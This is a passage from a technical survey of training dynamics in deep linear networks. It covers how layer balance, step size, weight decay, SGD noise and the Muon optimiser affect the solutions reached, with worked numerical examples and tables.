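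After the first coordinate has grown, the network fits the data as well as it can with that coordinate, and the race continues among the others, which keep the progress they have already made. A coordinate that has grown keeps its sign but can shrink back to zero, so the network can drop it again, which greedy low-rank learning cannot do. Zhao and colleagues proved that the sequence ends after finitely many steps at a minimum of R.

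### Fully connected networks with one output

In a fully connected network with one output, the solution found by gradient descent approaches the minimum-norm solution, rather than a sparse one, as the initial weights shrink to zero. When the initial weights are not vanishingly small, the relative size of the layers' initial weights determines how far the solution is from the minimum-norm one.

The simplest case has a single hidden unit, whose first-layer weights form a row vector b and whose second-layer weight is a number a. The network computes w = ab, and gradient flow conserves λ = a² − ‖b‖². Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, extending a theorem of Azulay and colleagues for λ ≥ 0, proved that gradient flow ends at the perfect fit that minimises

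⅓ (κ − 2λ) √(κ + λ) − √(κ_0 − λ) (w·w_0)/‖w_0‖, with κ = √(λ² + 4‖w‖²).

Here w_0 is the initial w and κ_0 is the initial κ. The theorem assumes that w never passes through zero. The first term favours small solutions and the second favours the starting direction. Since κ − λ equals 2‖b‖², the condition for a minimum means that b has changed only by a combination of training inputs. The penalty therefore expresses the same constraint as the frozen part of the first layer.

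The effect of λ can be large. The three networks below all start by computing (0.5, 0) and train on x = (1, 2) with target 2:

| a | b | λ | Solution reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.05, 0) | 100 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| 0.71 | (0.71, 0) | 0 | (1.00, 0.50) |
| 0.05 | (10, 0) | −100 | (2.00, 0.00) |

The first network ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting function, as one-layer regression does. The third keeps its starting direction and only changes in length. The velocity of w explains both results. It is the negative gradient multiplied by

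½(κ + λ) I + ½(κ − λ) ww^T/‖w‖²,

with w written as a column. For large positive λ this is close to λI, and training is lazy. For large negative λ it is close to |λ| ww^T/‖w‖², which lets w move only along its own direction.

If the data also determine the direction, as whitened inputs do, a network with large negative λ first fits as well as it can along its starting direction, then turns towards the teacher at a rate of about ‖M‖²/|λ|. Kunin and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime because the kernel changes only in the second stage. For a teacher of length 1 and λ = −100, the first stage takes a time of about 0.01 and the second a time of order 100.

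Azulay and colleagues obtained these penalties by rescaling time. Multiplying the velocity of w by a positive number that depends on w changes how fast w moves along its path, but not the path itself. With the right multiplier, the rescaled equation corresponds to a penalty, although the original does not. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that no penalty added to the loss can reproduce the effect of three or more layers, because the new penalty depends on the starting point and only ranks solutions that fit the data perfectly.

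Kunin and colleagues used the same device for balanced networks of any depth N, where the end point minimises

N/(N + 1) ‖w‖^{(N+1)/N} − ‖w_0‖^{1/N} (w·w_0)/‖w_0‖.

Deeper balanced networks stay closer to their starting direction. In the example, a balanced start at (0.5, 0) leads to (1.00, 0.50) with two layers and (1.20, 0.40) with four, and the solution approaches (2, 0) as the number of layers grows.

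### Several outputs

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the whole path of training for two-layer networks with several outputs. They assume whitened inputs, a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of input and output, and W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T = λI at the start. If the weights also start aligned with the teacher, each mode of size s follows the equation of the two-weight example,

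dw/dt = √(λ² + 4w²) (s − w).

The solution is a logistic curve for λ = 0. As |λ| grows, it approaches w = s(1 − e^{−|λ|t}), in which every mode learns at the same rate. For a teacher with modes 2 and 1, starting from w = 0 (or from w = 10^-4 when λ = 0, since that network cannot leave zero), the times are:

| λ | Mode of size 2 half learned at t = | Mode of size 1 half learned at t = |
|---|---|---|
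| 0 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

Unequal layers speed up training but remove the order in which modes appear, and with it the benefit of early stopping against noise.

The hidden layer also ends up different, although W is the same. For a mode of size s, the squared singular values of W_1 and W_2 end at √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 and √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2. With λ = 10, the squared singular values for the two modes are 0.39 and 0.10 in the first layer and 10.4 and 10.1 in the second. The second layer is close to a multiple of an orthogonal matrix and carries almost no information about the task, while the first layer is small but has learned the modes. Dominé and colleagues call this semi-structured lazy learning. In lazy learning with large random weights in both layers, neither layer acquires structure.

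Balanced layers make the solution more robust to noise in the weights. In a network with equally many inputs and outputs, adding random noise to the trained weights increases the loss by an amount proportional, to leading order, to the sum of squared weights. For this teacher, that sum is 6 when the layers are balanced (λ = 0) and 21 at λ = 10. However, unbalanced layers help when the task changes. Under exact gradient flow, a balanced network that has learned M cannot then learn −M, because its weights converge to a saddle point. Any nonzero λ avoids the saddle.

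When the layers have different shapes, the sign of λ can affect whether training is lazy or rich. Suppose the network has more inputs than outputs, with a hidden layer as narrow as the output. If λ is large and positive, the first layer does the learning, and training is lazy because that layer acts on every input direction. If λ is large and negative, the second layer learns first, but the nearly fixed first layer passes on only some of the input directions. A perfect fit then usually requires the first layer to turn, and the network enters the delayed rich regime. For networks with more outputs than inputs, the effects of the two signs are swapped. According to Kunin and colleagues, a hidden layer at least as wide as both input and output makes training lazy for either sign, and balanced weights make it rich for every shape.

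### The same function from different hidden layers

In *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, Varre, Vladarean and colleagues isolate the effect of scale on the hidden layer. They study inputs that need not be whitened, any number of outputs, and a very wide hidden layer. The columns of W_1 start perpendicular to each other, each with length √(2γ), and W_2 starts at zero. The earlier conditions of Min and colleagues imply that W then reaches the minimum-norm solution at every γ.

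The weights, by contrast, depend on γ. Among all weights that fit the data, Varre and colleagues proved, gradient flow reaches a minimum of

½‖W_1‖² + ½‖W_2‖² − γ log det(W_1^T W_1).

The logarithm, weighted by γ, favors a W_1 that is large in every direction. With k outputs, the first k singular values of W_1 end at (√(σ² + γ²) + γ)^{1/2}, where σ is the corresponding singular value of W, and the rest stay at √(2γ).

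In the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and target 2, W ends at (0.4, 0.8) for every γ. For γ = 0.001, the singular values of W_1 are 0.95 and 0.04, so the hidden layer has almost rank 1 and represents only the direction relevant to the task. For γ = 10, they are 4.48 and 4.47, so the hidden layer still scales both input directions almost equally. In regression with complete outputs, therefore, rich and lazy training can learn the same function with entirely different features.

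Azulay and colleagues object to the word "rich" for fully connected regression from vanishing weights because, although the kernel changes during training, a fixed kernel could also have reached the same solution. They call this limit the "Anti-NTK" regime, after the neural tangent kernel.

### Width and random weights

Wide layers with random weights lead to lazy training even when the initial outputs are small. Suppose a two-layer network has h hidden units and independent random weights with standard deviation α. The entries of W = W_2 W_1 start with magnitude about α²√h, because each is a sum of h terms with random signs. The matrices W_1^T W_1 and W_2 W_2^T, which set the speed of training, have diagonal entries of about α²h, because those sums contain only squares. With α = 0.01 and a million hidden units, the initial outputs are about 0.1, but α²h is 100.

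Woodworth and colleagues found that α²h separates the regimes. They proved that when the measurements commute, h → ∞ and the initial function shrinks to zero, training minimises the penalty Q of the singular values of W, with α²h replacing α² up to a constant. The penalty is close to the nuclear norm when α²h is small and to the sum of squares when it is large. In their matrix completion experiments, where the measurements do not commute, training with small α²h also recovered the low-rank teacher, with almost the smallest nuclear norm.

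Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, found that a single network can be lazy and rich at the same time. For a wide two-layer network with random weights and any loss in W, they showed that approximately

dW/dt = −(WW^T + θ²I)^{1/2} ∇ℓ(W) − ∇ℓ(W) (W^T W + θ²I)^{1/2}, with θ = α²h.

Singular values of W well below θ change as they would in one-layer regression with a step size 2θ times as large, while those well above θ follow the balanced end-to-end equation. For an aligned mode, the equation is the one Dominé and colleagues solved, with 2θ in place of λ.

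The equation closes because the conserved matrix of such a network is close to θ(P_1 − P_2), where P_1 and P_2 project onto perpendicular subspaces of the hidden layer, one with as many dimensions as there are outputs and the other with as many as there are inputs. This is nearly the second of the two cases in Tao's classification of exact closed equations. With d inputs, d outputs and h hidden units, the relative error is of order √(d/h).

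In purely balanced training from a random start, each mode has an even chance of starting with the wrong sign and getting stuck at zero. The mixture prevents this because (WW^T + θ²I)^{1/2} is always invertible when θ is above zero. The initial lazy phase also aligns W with the target before any singular value exceeds θ and starts growing faster.

Tu and colleagues applied this to a d×d teacher of low rank, whose nonzero singular values are of order d, observed with noise in every entry. If θ grows more slowly than d, the teacher's modes cross the threshold and are learned before the network fits the noise, so stopping at the right time recovers the teacher. If θ grows faster than d, all modes stay lazy. At any time, the network has then learned the same fraction of the noise as of the teacher, so no stopping time gives a small error.

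One simulation used a rank-5 teacher, initial weights of variance d^{−1.85} and width d^{2.25}. For d = 100, this would give a standard deviation of 0.014, about 32,000 hidden units and θ = 6.3. The five largest singular values grew faster as they crossed θ, and the test error was lowest in the short interval before the others caught up. The formula applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

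### Deep random networks

*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) describes how the training of deep linear networks, from random weights on random data, depends on width, depth, number of examples and degree of richness. The theory reproduces the advantage of wider networks throughout training. It also reproduces hyperparameter transfer, in which settings tuned on a small network, such as the step size, work well on a larger one.

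Infinitely wide networks can stay in the rich regime if the output layer is scaled down enough. In the mean-field scaling, weights have variance 1, each hidden layer is multiplied by 1/√h, and the output is multiplied by 1/h. As h grows, the initial function goes to zero, but the hidden layers still change by a fixed amount during training.

For this scaling, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, computed what a single gradient step does to each hidden layer. Let K be the n×n matrix of inner products between n training inputs, divided by the input dimension d, and let y hold the targets. As the width goes to infinity, the inner products between the hidden vectors of layer ℓ start at K and become

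K + (η²c_ℓ/n²) K yy^T K, with c_ℓ = 1² + 2² + ⋯ + ℓ².

The added matrix has rank 1 and points along the targets. The factor c_ℓ is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers, so one step changes later layers far more than early ones.

Bhandarkar and Hanin tested whether the new features help by fitting ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights, to the hidden vectors before and after the step. The step multiplies the ridge predictions by a single constant of at least 1. Without a ridge penalty the constant is exactly 1, which agrees with the earlier result that a perfect fit in a linear network does not benefit from learned features. With a penalty, the constant reverses some of the shrinkage that the penalty causes, which reduces the systematic error but amplifies the noise.

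The trade pays off only if the inputs have structure that matches the teacher. Suppose the inputs have a spiked covariance, with variance 1 + g along the spike and 1 elsewhere, the teacher's cosine to the spike is A, the noise variance is σ², and r = n/d is below 1. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that a suitable step and penalty beat every ridge regression on the original inputs if

(1 + gr)² / [g(1 + g)(1 − r)²] < A²/σ² < (1 + gr)³ / [g(1 + g)(1 − r)³].

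For r = 0.2, this range is 0.13 to 0.48 when g = 10 and 5.5 to 7.2 when g = 0.25, so a weak spike requires much cleaner data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the spike is perpendicular to the teacher, no choice of step size and penalty beats the best ridge regression on the original inputs.

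## What do step size, noise, weight decay and the choice of optimiser change?

Most of the results so far describe gradient flow on the unregularised loss. Practical training takes finite steps, estimates each gradient from a small random batch, usually shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and often uses an optimiser other than gradient descent. These choices affect the individual layers and the path of training, and they can also change W when several maps fit the data.

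### Step size and sharpness

The sharpness of a minimum is the largest curvature of the loss there, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to all the weights). Along a direction with curvature c, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. This distance shrinks only if c is below 2/η, so gradient descent can settle only at minima with sharpness below 2/η.

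In the two-weight example, with loss ½(ab − 1)², the sharpness of a perfect fit is a² + b². Its smallest possible value is 2, at (1, 1), and it is 4.47 at (2.06, 0.49), where gradient flow from (2, 0) ends. Gradient descent cannot settle at the second point with a step size above about 0.45, or at any perfect fit with a step size above 1.

Finite steps also break the conservation law. One update changes the imbalance a² − b² to

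(a² − b²)[1 − η²(1 − ab)²],

so each step reduces the imbalance unless the error is very large, and small errors hardly affect it. From the start (2, 0), the end point depends on the step size:

| Step size η | End point (a, b) | Final a² − b² | Sharpness | Stability limit 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.06, 0.49) | 4 | 4.47 | none |
| 0.1 | (2.04, 0.49) | 3.94 | 4.42 | 20 |
| 0.4 | (1.83, 0.55) | 3.06 | 3.65 | 5 |
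| 0.5 | (1.46, 0.68) | 1.68 | 2.61 | 4 |

With a step size of 0.5, the product ab jumps to 2, falls back to 0 and then approaches 1. These large errors remove more than half of the imbalance between a and b, and the run ends at a flatter minimum than gradient flow would reach.

With a step above 1, training may still not diverge. From (0.1, 0.1) with a step of 1.1, the product ends up alternating between 0.66 and 1.25. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, analysed this behaviour for networks of any depth that learn a fully observed matrix. They showed that balanced layers give the flattest perfect fit, with sharpness

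N s_1^{2−2/N},

where s_1 is the teacher's largest singular value. The formula follows from a single mode. If N equal weights have the product s, the derivative of the product with respect to each weight is s^{1−1/N}, and the curvature is the sum of the squares of these N derivatives. For s_1 = 2, gradient descent can therefore settle only with steps below 0.5 at depth 2, 0.26 at depth 3 and 0.18 at depth 4. These limits are four to five times as large as the step sizes for which Chou and colleagues proved convergence.

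Ghosh and colleagues also considered initialisations where the last layer is zero and the others are a small multiple of the identity. They proved that for step sizes between a mode's stability limit and √2 times that limit, the mode's imbalance never grows and strictly shrinks whenever the mode is below its target. Because the mode keeps oscillating around its target, the imbalance tends to zero. With step sizes below the limit, the oscillations die out and the imbalance stops shrinking.

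Only the strongest modes oscillate, because each mode has its own step-size limit, 2/(N s^{2−2/N}), which falls as s grows. In one experiment, a three-layer network learned a 50×50 matrix with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9, whose limits are 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. A step between the first two limits makes only the largest mode oscillate, and a step above the third makes all three oscillate. With still longer steps, the oscillation cycles through 4 values, then 8, and then becomes chaotic. The theorem describes the pattern after the layers have become balanced, and it assumes that their singular vectors already match the teacher's.

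Input covariance affects sharpness as well. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, studied networks with one output. For the loss used here, they showed that every perfect fit that computes w has a sharpness of at least

N ‖w‖^{2−2/N} a,

where a is the input variance along the direction of w. With whitened inputs, the flattest fit attains this bound. The bound grows in proportion to depth, so deeper networks need smaller steps. In their experiments, training failed once the step exceeded about 2 divided by the bound, whatever the initial scale. Below this value it succeeded from a wide range of initial scales, including some where the initial sharpness was far above 2/η.

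The loss allows fits much sharper than this bound, since multiplying one layer by a large number and dividing the next by the same number leaves W unchanged and raises the sharpness without limit. Marion and Chizat proved that small initial weights prevent this. If Σ is invertible and the weights start small enough for the depth, gradient flow ends at a minimum whose sharpness is at most 4Λ/λ times the smallest possible, where Λ and λ are the largest and smallest variances along the principal directions of the inputs. This factor is 4 for whitened inputs and 36 for variances of 9 and 1, at every width and depth. The bound holds because every layer ends close to a rank-1 matrix and all the layers have nearly the same norm. Marion and Chizat also proved a similar bound, with a different constant, for layers that start near the identity.

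In the experiments, the final sharpness rose with the initial scale until it reached about 2/η. At that point the step size, rather than the initial weights, determined how sharp the minimum could be. All these minima compute the same map because Σ is invertible, so here flatness affects training stability but not test error.

### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. This is the same as gradient descent on the loss plus (μ/2) Σ_j ‖W_j‖², where ‖W_j‖² is the sum of the squared entries of layer j. Unlike implicit bias, this penalty is explicit, and the resulting penalty on W is its smallest value over all ways of factoring W into layers.

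For a single mode, the cheapest division is easy to find. Suppose N positive weights have the product σ. The average of their squares is at least the geometric mean of the squares, σ^{2/N}, so the sum of squares is at least Nσ^{2/N}, with equality when all the weights are σ^{1/N}. For matrices, Hölder's inequality for singular values gives

Σ_i σ_i^{2/N} ≤ Π_j (‖W_j‖²)^{1/N} ≤ (1/N) Σ_j ‖W_j‖²,

where the second step compares the same two means. Balanced layers turn both inequalities into equalities, so the smallest total squared weight that produces W is

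N Σ_i σ_i^{2/N}.

Wang and Jacot, in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, credit this identity to Dai and colleagues (2021). At depth 2 the penalty is twice the nuclear norm. As the depth N grows, σ^{2/N} approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value σ, so the penalty per layer approaches the rank.

With two layers, the penalised loss has no poor local minima, so gradient descent almost surely finds a global minimum. For a small μ, that minimum is close to the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the solution the nuclear-norm conjecture predicted for small initial weights. In the 4×4 counterexample of Li and colleagues, weight decay therefore leads close to the rank-2 completion, whereas small initial weights alone lead to the rank-1 completion.

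With three layers, the two biases can also favour different solutions. In the earlier example with two diagonal measurement matrices, training without weight decay from a tiny multiple of the identity ends at the diagonal matrix (1.1, 1, 0), for which Σσ^{2/3} is 2.07. Putting √1.1 in positions (1,2) and (2,1) leaves both measurements unchanged. The resulting matrix has rank 1, with nonzero singular value 2.1, which lowers the sum to 1.64. This matrix therefore has a lower weight decay penalty, although gradient descent does not necessarily find it.

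Weight decay also erases traces of the initial weights that gradient flow alone would preserve. It adds −μW_j to the velocity of each layer, so the matrices that gradient flow conserves shrink in proportion to e^{−2μt}. In regression with missing input directions, the part of the first layer that the data never change shrinks in proportion to e^{−μt}. A run that keeps fitting the data therefore approaches the minimum-norm solution even when its initial weights are large.

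In deep networks, however, weight decay can stop training before it begins. When N equal weights of size a learn a mode of size s,

da/dt = a^{N−1}(s − a^N) − μa,

so a small weight grows only if s a^{N−2} is above μ. At depth 2 this condition does not involve a. At greater depth, weights that start too small shrink to zero. For s = 1 and μ = 0.001, each weight must start above 0.001 at depth 3 and above 0.032 at depth 4, so a start of 0.01 succeeds with three layers and fails with four.

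The zero map is therefore a local minimum at depth 3 and above, and there can be others of different rank. Wang and Jacot proved that, as the penalty goes to zero, one local minimum approaches a matrix of the lowest rank that fits the data. Gradient descent can still end at a higher-rank local minimum, which fits the data almost as well and is also stable under small changes to the weights.

### Noise and the order of learning

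Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the gradient over all the data with the gradient over a random batch. Each example's gradient is proportional to the network's error on that example, so if the targets contain no noise, the randomness disappears once the network fits them perfectly.

Corlouer and colleagues modelled SGD as gradient flow plus random kicks. They assumed whitened Gaussian inputs, new examples in every batch, and weights that stay balanced and aligned with the teacher. Each mode then evolves separately. For batches of b examples, the variance of the kicks per unit of time is

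(η/b) N² w^{4−4/N} · 2(s − w)².

The noise acting on a mode of strength w is weak while w is tiny and vanishes when w reaches its final value s. In a network of depth N, the noise is strongest when w is (2N − 2)/(3N − 2) of s, which is one half at depth 2 and 0.6 at depth 4. In Corlouer and colleagues' experiment with four layers, the predicted noise peaks coincided with the rise of each mode.

With the noise of SGD, the six-layer network described earlier learned the five modes in the same order as with gradient descent, but more slowly. The model reproduces the order better than the speed. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the model took about 30.

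Without noise in the targets, each mode ends exactly at s. With target noise of variance σ², it keeps fluctuating around a value near s, with a variance of about (ηN/2b) σ² s^{2−2/N}. For a network of depth N = 4 with s = 1, σ² = 0.1, step size η = 0.01 and batch size b = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.045.

In this setting M is the only perfect fit, so noise can change the path training takes but not which map fits the data perfectly. Researchers can test whether noise influences the choice between fits only by using data that allow more than one perfect fit, or noise that persists after the network has fitted the data.

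### How noise leads to sparser solutions

Diagonal networks show the effect most clearly. In the two-layer model w_i = u_i² − v_i², gradient flow keeps the product u_i v_i at α², and a smaller α gives a sparser solution. A finite step instead multiplies u_i by 1 − ηg_i and v_i by 1 + ηg_i, where g_i comes from the current batch, up to a constant factor. Their product shrinks by the factor

1 − η²g_i².

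The imbalance a² − b² shrank earlier by the same algebra. Single-example gradients vary around their average, so their mean square is larger than the square of the full-data gradient, and SGD reduces the product more than gradient descent with the same step size.

In *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) studied a continuous-time model of SGD with fewer examples than coordinates. They proved that, with high probability, the run converges to a perfect fit that minimises the penalty of Woodworth and colleagues with a smaller α_i for each coordinate. The logarithm of the factor by which α_i shrinks is proportional to the step size, the mean square of the ith input coordinate and the total loss accumulated over the run, so slower training produces a sparser solution.

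Pesme and colleagues tested this on 40 random examples with 100 coordinates, only 5 of which the teacher used. From the same initial weights, SGD generalised better than gradient descent. They then calculated the reduced α_i from an SGD run that had started at 0.01. Gradient descent started from those values reached approximately the same solution. Adding noise to the targets during training keeps the gradients large for longer and makes the solution even sparser, but too much noise can prevent convergence.

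The effect of noise depends on its structure. In SGD, the noise in each layer's update is a combination of training inputs multiplied by the current weights, so the end point still satisfies the condition for a minimum of the penalty. Noise of equal strength in every direction would not preserve this condition.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, analysed diagonal networks of any depth trained with finite steps. For a model with positive coefficients, they proved that gradient descent ends where gradient flow would end from a shifted start. The shift is at most proportional to the largest step size, so it vanishes as the steps shrink. Their formula for a single step shows that the shift always makes the effective start smaller, as in the two-layer case. They extended the analysis to coefficients of either sign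 and to SGD, and related the solutions to minimising a weighted sum of absolute values. Earlier work needed exponentially small steps to apply the gradient-flow result to gradient descent.

These results do not carry over directly to fully connected networks, where small initial weights lead to the minimum-norm solution instead of a sparse one. Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, therefore studied networks in which every layer below the last is a rank-1 matrix u v^T. Under gradient flow, such a network is equivalent to a deeper fully connected network with a special initialisation, whereas a fully connected network that starts diagonal does not stay diagonal. They found that sampling noise makes the solution depend less on the initial weights, but only in networks with more than one layer. In one-layer regression, every batch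 gradient is a combination of training inputs, so SGD and gradient descent reach the same solution.

### Noise that persists after the fit

Random noise in the targets can also move a fully connected network out of the lazy regime. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, considered a wide two-layer network with one output, whose initial weights are large enough for lazy training. At each step, they add or subtract a fixed amount σ at random to the target of one example. Let w_i be the first-layer weights into hidden unit i, and let a_i be its second-layer weight. If the error on the current input x, including the noise, is r, one step changes ‖w_i‖² − a_i² by

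−η²r²[(w_i·x)² − a_i²‖x‖²].

In a wide network, the second-layer weights are tiny, so the bracket is almost always positive and the first-layer weights shrink. The added noise prevents r from vanishing, so these weights keep shrinking even after the network has fitted the data. Zhang and colleagues proved that all hidden units leave the lazy regime after a number of steps proportional to √(log h)/(η²σ²√h), where h is the width. In a second phase, the units turn towards the map that fits the data.

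The proof assumes very small steps, Gaussian inputs, a teacher with a small norm and, for the second phase, at least 1/η² training examples. That many examples will often determine the map, so the result mainly concerns the hidden layer. In an experiment on a nonlinear 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, randomly changing 5% to 20% of the labels during training raised test accuracy by about 1.5%.

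Noise can also favour flat minima among maps that differ. The sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, its trace, is another measure of flatness. For a two-layer network at a perfect fit, with whitened inputs and every output observed, the trace is

d_out ‖W_1‖² + d_in ‖W_2‖²,

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The cheapest way of dividing W between the layers brings this down to 2√(d_in d_out) times the nuclear norm of W. Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, showed that the connection holds approximately at every depth above 1 when the measurements have the restricted isometry property. The flattest fit then has nearly the smallest nuclear norm. So flatness in this sense favours the same quantity at every depth, whereas the penalty from weight decay moves towards the rank as depth grows.

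### Jumps to lower rank

Wang and Jacot studied matrix completion in networks of depth 3 or more, trained on one randomly chosen entry at a time. In this setting, weight decay prevents the noise from vanishing. It pulls the weights slightly away from a perfect fit, so the individual entries continue to produce nonzero gradients.

Suppose that by chance the entries sampled over a long stretch of steps all come from the same r columns. Weight decay then shrinks the other columns almost to zero, because no sampled entries counteract it there, and the rank of W falls to about r. Once a singular value is small enough, the loss increases it more slowly than weight decay reduces it, so it cannot grow back. Wang and Jacot proved that, for small enough steps and weight decay, SGD eventually reaches a region of rank r or less and never leaves it, for every r ≥ 1. If training continues long enough,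 the rank therefore falls to 1 or 0 even when the teacher has a higher rank. A common simplification of SGD, which models its noise as equally strong in all directions, would also allow jumps back to higher rank.

The guaranteed waiting times are too long to observe. In a 2×2 problem with weight decay 0.1 and step size 0.2, the guarantee requires sampling the same column for roughly 50 steps in a row, which has a probability of about 10^-15. Actual jumps are much more frequent. Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network on the matrix with rows (1, ?) and (0.25, 1), which has rank 1 only if the missing entry is 4. The jump came after about 2,000 steps. Runs that switched to small steps and weak weight decay after the jump recovered the missing entry, while those that switched earlier ended at rank 2. When 0.25 was replaced with 0.1, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps,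 but none of the five three-layer networks did.

The theorem relies on sampling each entry independently. Most training code instead shuffles the data and uses every example once per pass. A jump would then have to happen within a pass, which may be impossible in some problems.

The studies of noise differ in what the data and the training method leave open:

| Study | Setting | What noise changes |
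|---|---|---|
| Corlouer and colleagues | Fully connected; whitened inputs, every output | The speed, but not the order of learning |
| Pesme and colleagues | Diagonal, two layers; fewer examples than coordinates | The fit becomes sparser |
| Lyu and Zhu | Rank-1 layers; fewer examples than coordinates | The fit depends less on the initial weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fully connected, two layers; large initial weights, noisy targets | Training moves from lazy to rich |
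| Wang and Jacot | Fully connected, three or more layers; missing entries, weight decay | The rank can fall but not rise |

Corlouer and colleagues' result therefore does not contradict the others. None of the theorems covers SGD on a fully connected network trained on matrix completion without weight decay or target noise.

### Muon

Muon is an optimiser that has spread quickly because it trains networks faster than earlier methods, and it was used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. For each layer, Muon adds up past gradients with decreasing weights (momentum), then replaces the resulting matrix, U S V^T, with approximately U V^T, in which all nonzero singular values are 1. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) based their theory on Spectral GD, a simplified version that has no momentum and computes U V^T exactly.

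The effect on a deep linear network follows from the mode picture. For balanced, aligned layers, the gradient of each layer has one singular value per mode, and its size depends on how large the mode has grown and how far it still has to go. Spectral GD sets all of them to 1. The weight a that each layer contributes to a mode then grows at the same constant speed for every mode until the mode reaches its final size. From nearly zero weights, a mode at depth N follows

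w = t^N until t = s^{1/N}.

All unfinished modes therefore have the same size at any time, and those with the smallest target size finish first. In a two-layer network, a mode with target size 1 finishes at t = 1 and one with target size 2 at t = 1.41. Training does not stall near a saddle, because a tiny gradient produces as large an update as a big one. Dragutinović and colleagues credit the two-layer result to Vasudeva and colleagues.

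Input variances no longer affect the order either, as long as the modes match the principal directions, because Spectral GD discards the factor λ that multiplies each mode's gradient. This helps when some features are rare in the training data, since gradient descent would learn them late.

With this uniform growth, early stopping no longer protects against noise. In the earlier example of noisy training data, when the teacher mode of 2 passes its best value of 1.63, the largest noise mode has also reached 1.63, whereas under gradient descent it would still be much smaller.

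Spectral GD also reaches different layer weights from gradient flow. With one weight per layer, its updates have size 1 whatever the gradient, so two positive weights a and b whose product is below the target grow at equal speed. This conserves a − b, whereas gradient flow conserves a² − b². Starting from (2, 0) with target 1, spectral GD ends at (2.41, 0.41), where the sharpness is 6, compared with 4.47 for gradient flow.

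However, the map can remain the same. In ordinary regression, the rows of each update to the first layer are still combinations of training inputs, because the vectors in V span the same space as the rows of the gradient. The part of W_1 that acts on directions absent from the training inputs therefore stays fixed, as it does under gradient descent. A run that fits the data from vanishingly small weights still ends at the minimum-norm solution as long as the upper layers stay bounded. An optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, such as Adam, does not have this property.

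When only some of the outputs are observed, the optimiser can change the map the network learns. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network with 7 input domains and 7 output domains, a simplified version of a model that handles several kinds of data. Each input domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 as its own four perpendicular vectors, and the task always maps these numbers to four output vectors in the same way. Each domain has its own input or output weights, and all share one 64×64 hidden matrix. Training covered only 14 of the 49 domain pairs, matching each input domain j with output domains j and j + 1 (7 and 1 for j = 7).

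Both optimisers fitted the training pairs perfectly, but only SGD produced the correct outputs for the other 35 pairs. SGD learned a hidden matrix with a rank of about 4, which is enough for the shared task. Spectral GD, trained on random batches, learned each pair separately, and its hidden matrix had a much higher effective rank.

The task is a form of matrix completion with blocks instead of single entries. The observed blocks form a connected chain, and Bai and colleagues found that gradient descent from small weights reached the lowest rank when the data were connected. SGD can therefore apply the shared structure to unseen pairs. Spectral GD strengthens all directions at once, including those that only help to memorise particular pairs. The experiment does not show how often practical tasks have this structure.

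In another experiment, learning features one at a time was sometimes a disadvantage. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network with full Muon or SGD on handwritten digits, each with an extra pixel whose position indicated the label, and tested it on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached the higher peak accuracy because it learned the shape of the digit first and relied on the pixel only later. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, SGD learned it first, and Muon, which learned both features together, did better on the digits without the pixel.

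## How far do these results hold for nonlinear networks?

Practical networks are nonlinear, but almost every theorem so far concerns networks that can compute only linear maps. Many of the theorems also assume squared error, tiny initial weights or whitened inputs. A hidden unit with the common ReLU activation outputs max(z, 0) for input z, so different inputs to the network activate different sets of units. No single matrix W describes such a network, so a law for the singular values of W has no direct meaning for it.

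Some predictions of the linear theory still hold for nonlinear networks, though the support ranges from proofs to single experiments:

| Prediction from linear networks | Proofs for nonlinear networks | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring layers conserve a matrix | ReLU: only its diagonal; smooth activations: approximately, near zero weights | Weak alignment between layers in large networks |
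| Small weights cause a long wait, then a sudden drop in loss | First drop only | Several drops in small networks |
| Small weights lead to low rank | First drop only, in the later layers of very deep ReLU networks | Rank rises in steps |
| Depth strengthens the preference for low rank | None for classifiers with ReLU layers | Rank falls with depth in ReLU classifiers |
| Regression ends at the minimum-norm solution | No counterpart | None |

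### The conservation law with ReLU

In a linear network, the conservation law exists because we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers without changing the function. A ReLU network allows far fewer such changes. For a positive number c, max(cz, 0) equals c·max(z, 0), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged, but mixing two hidden units generally changes it.

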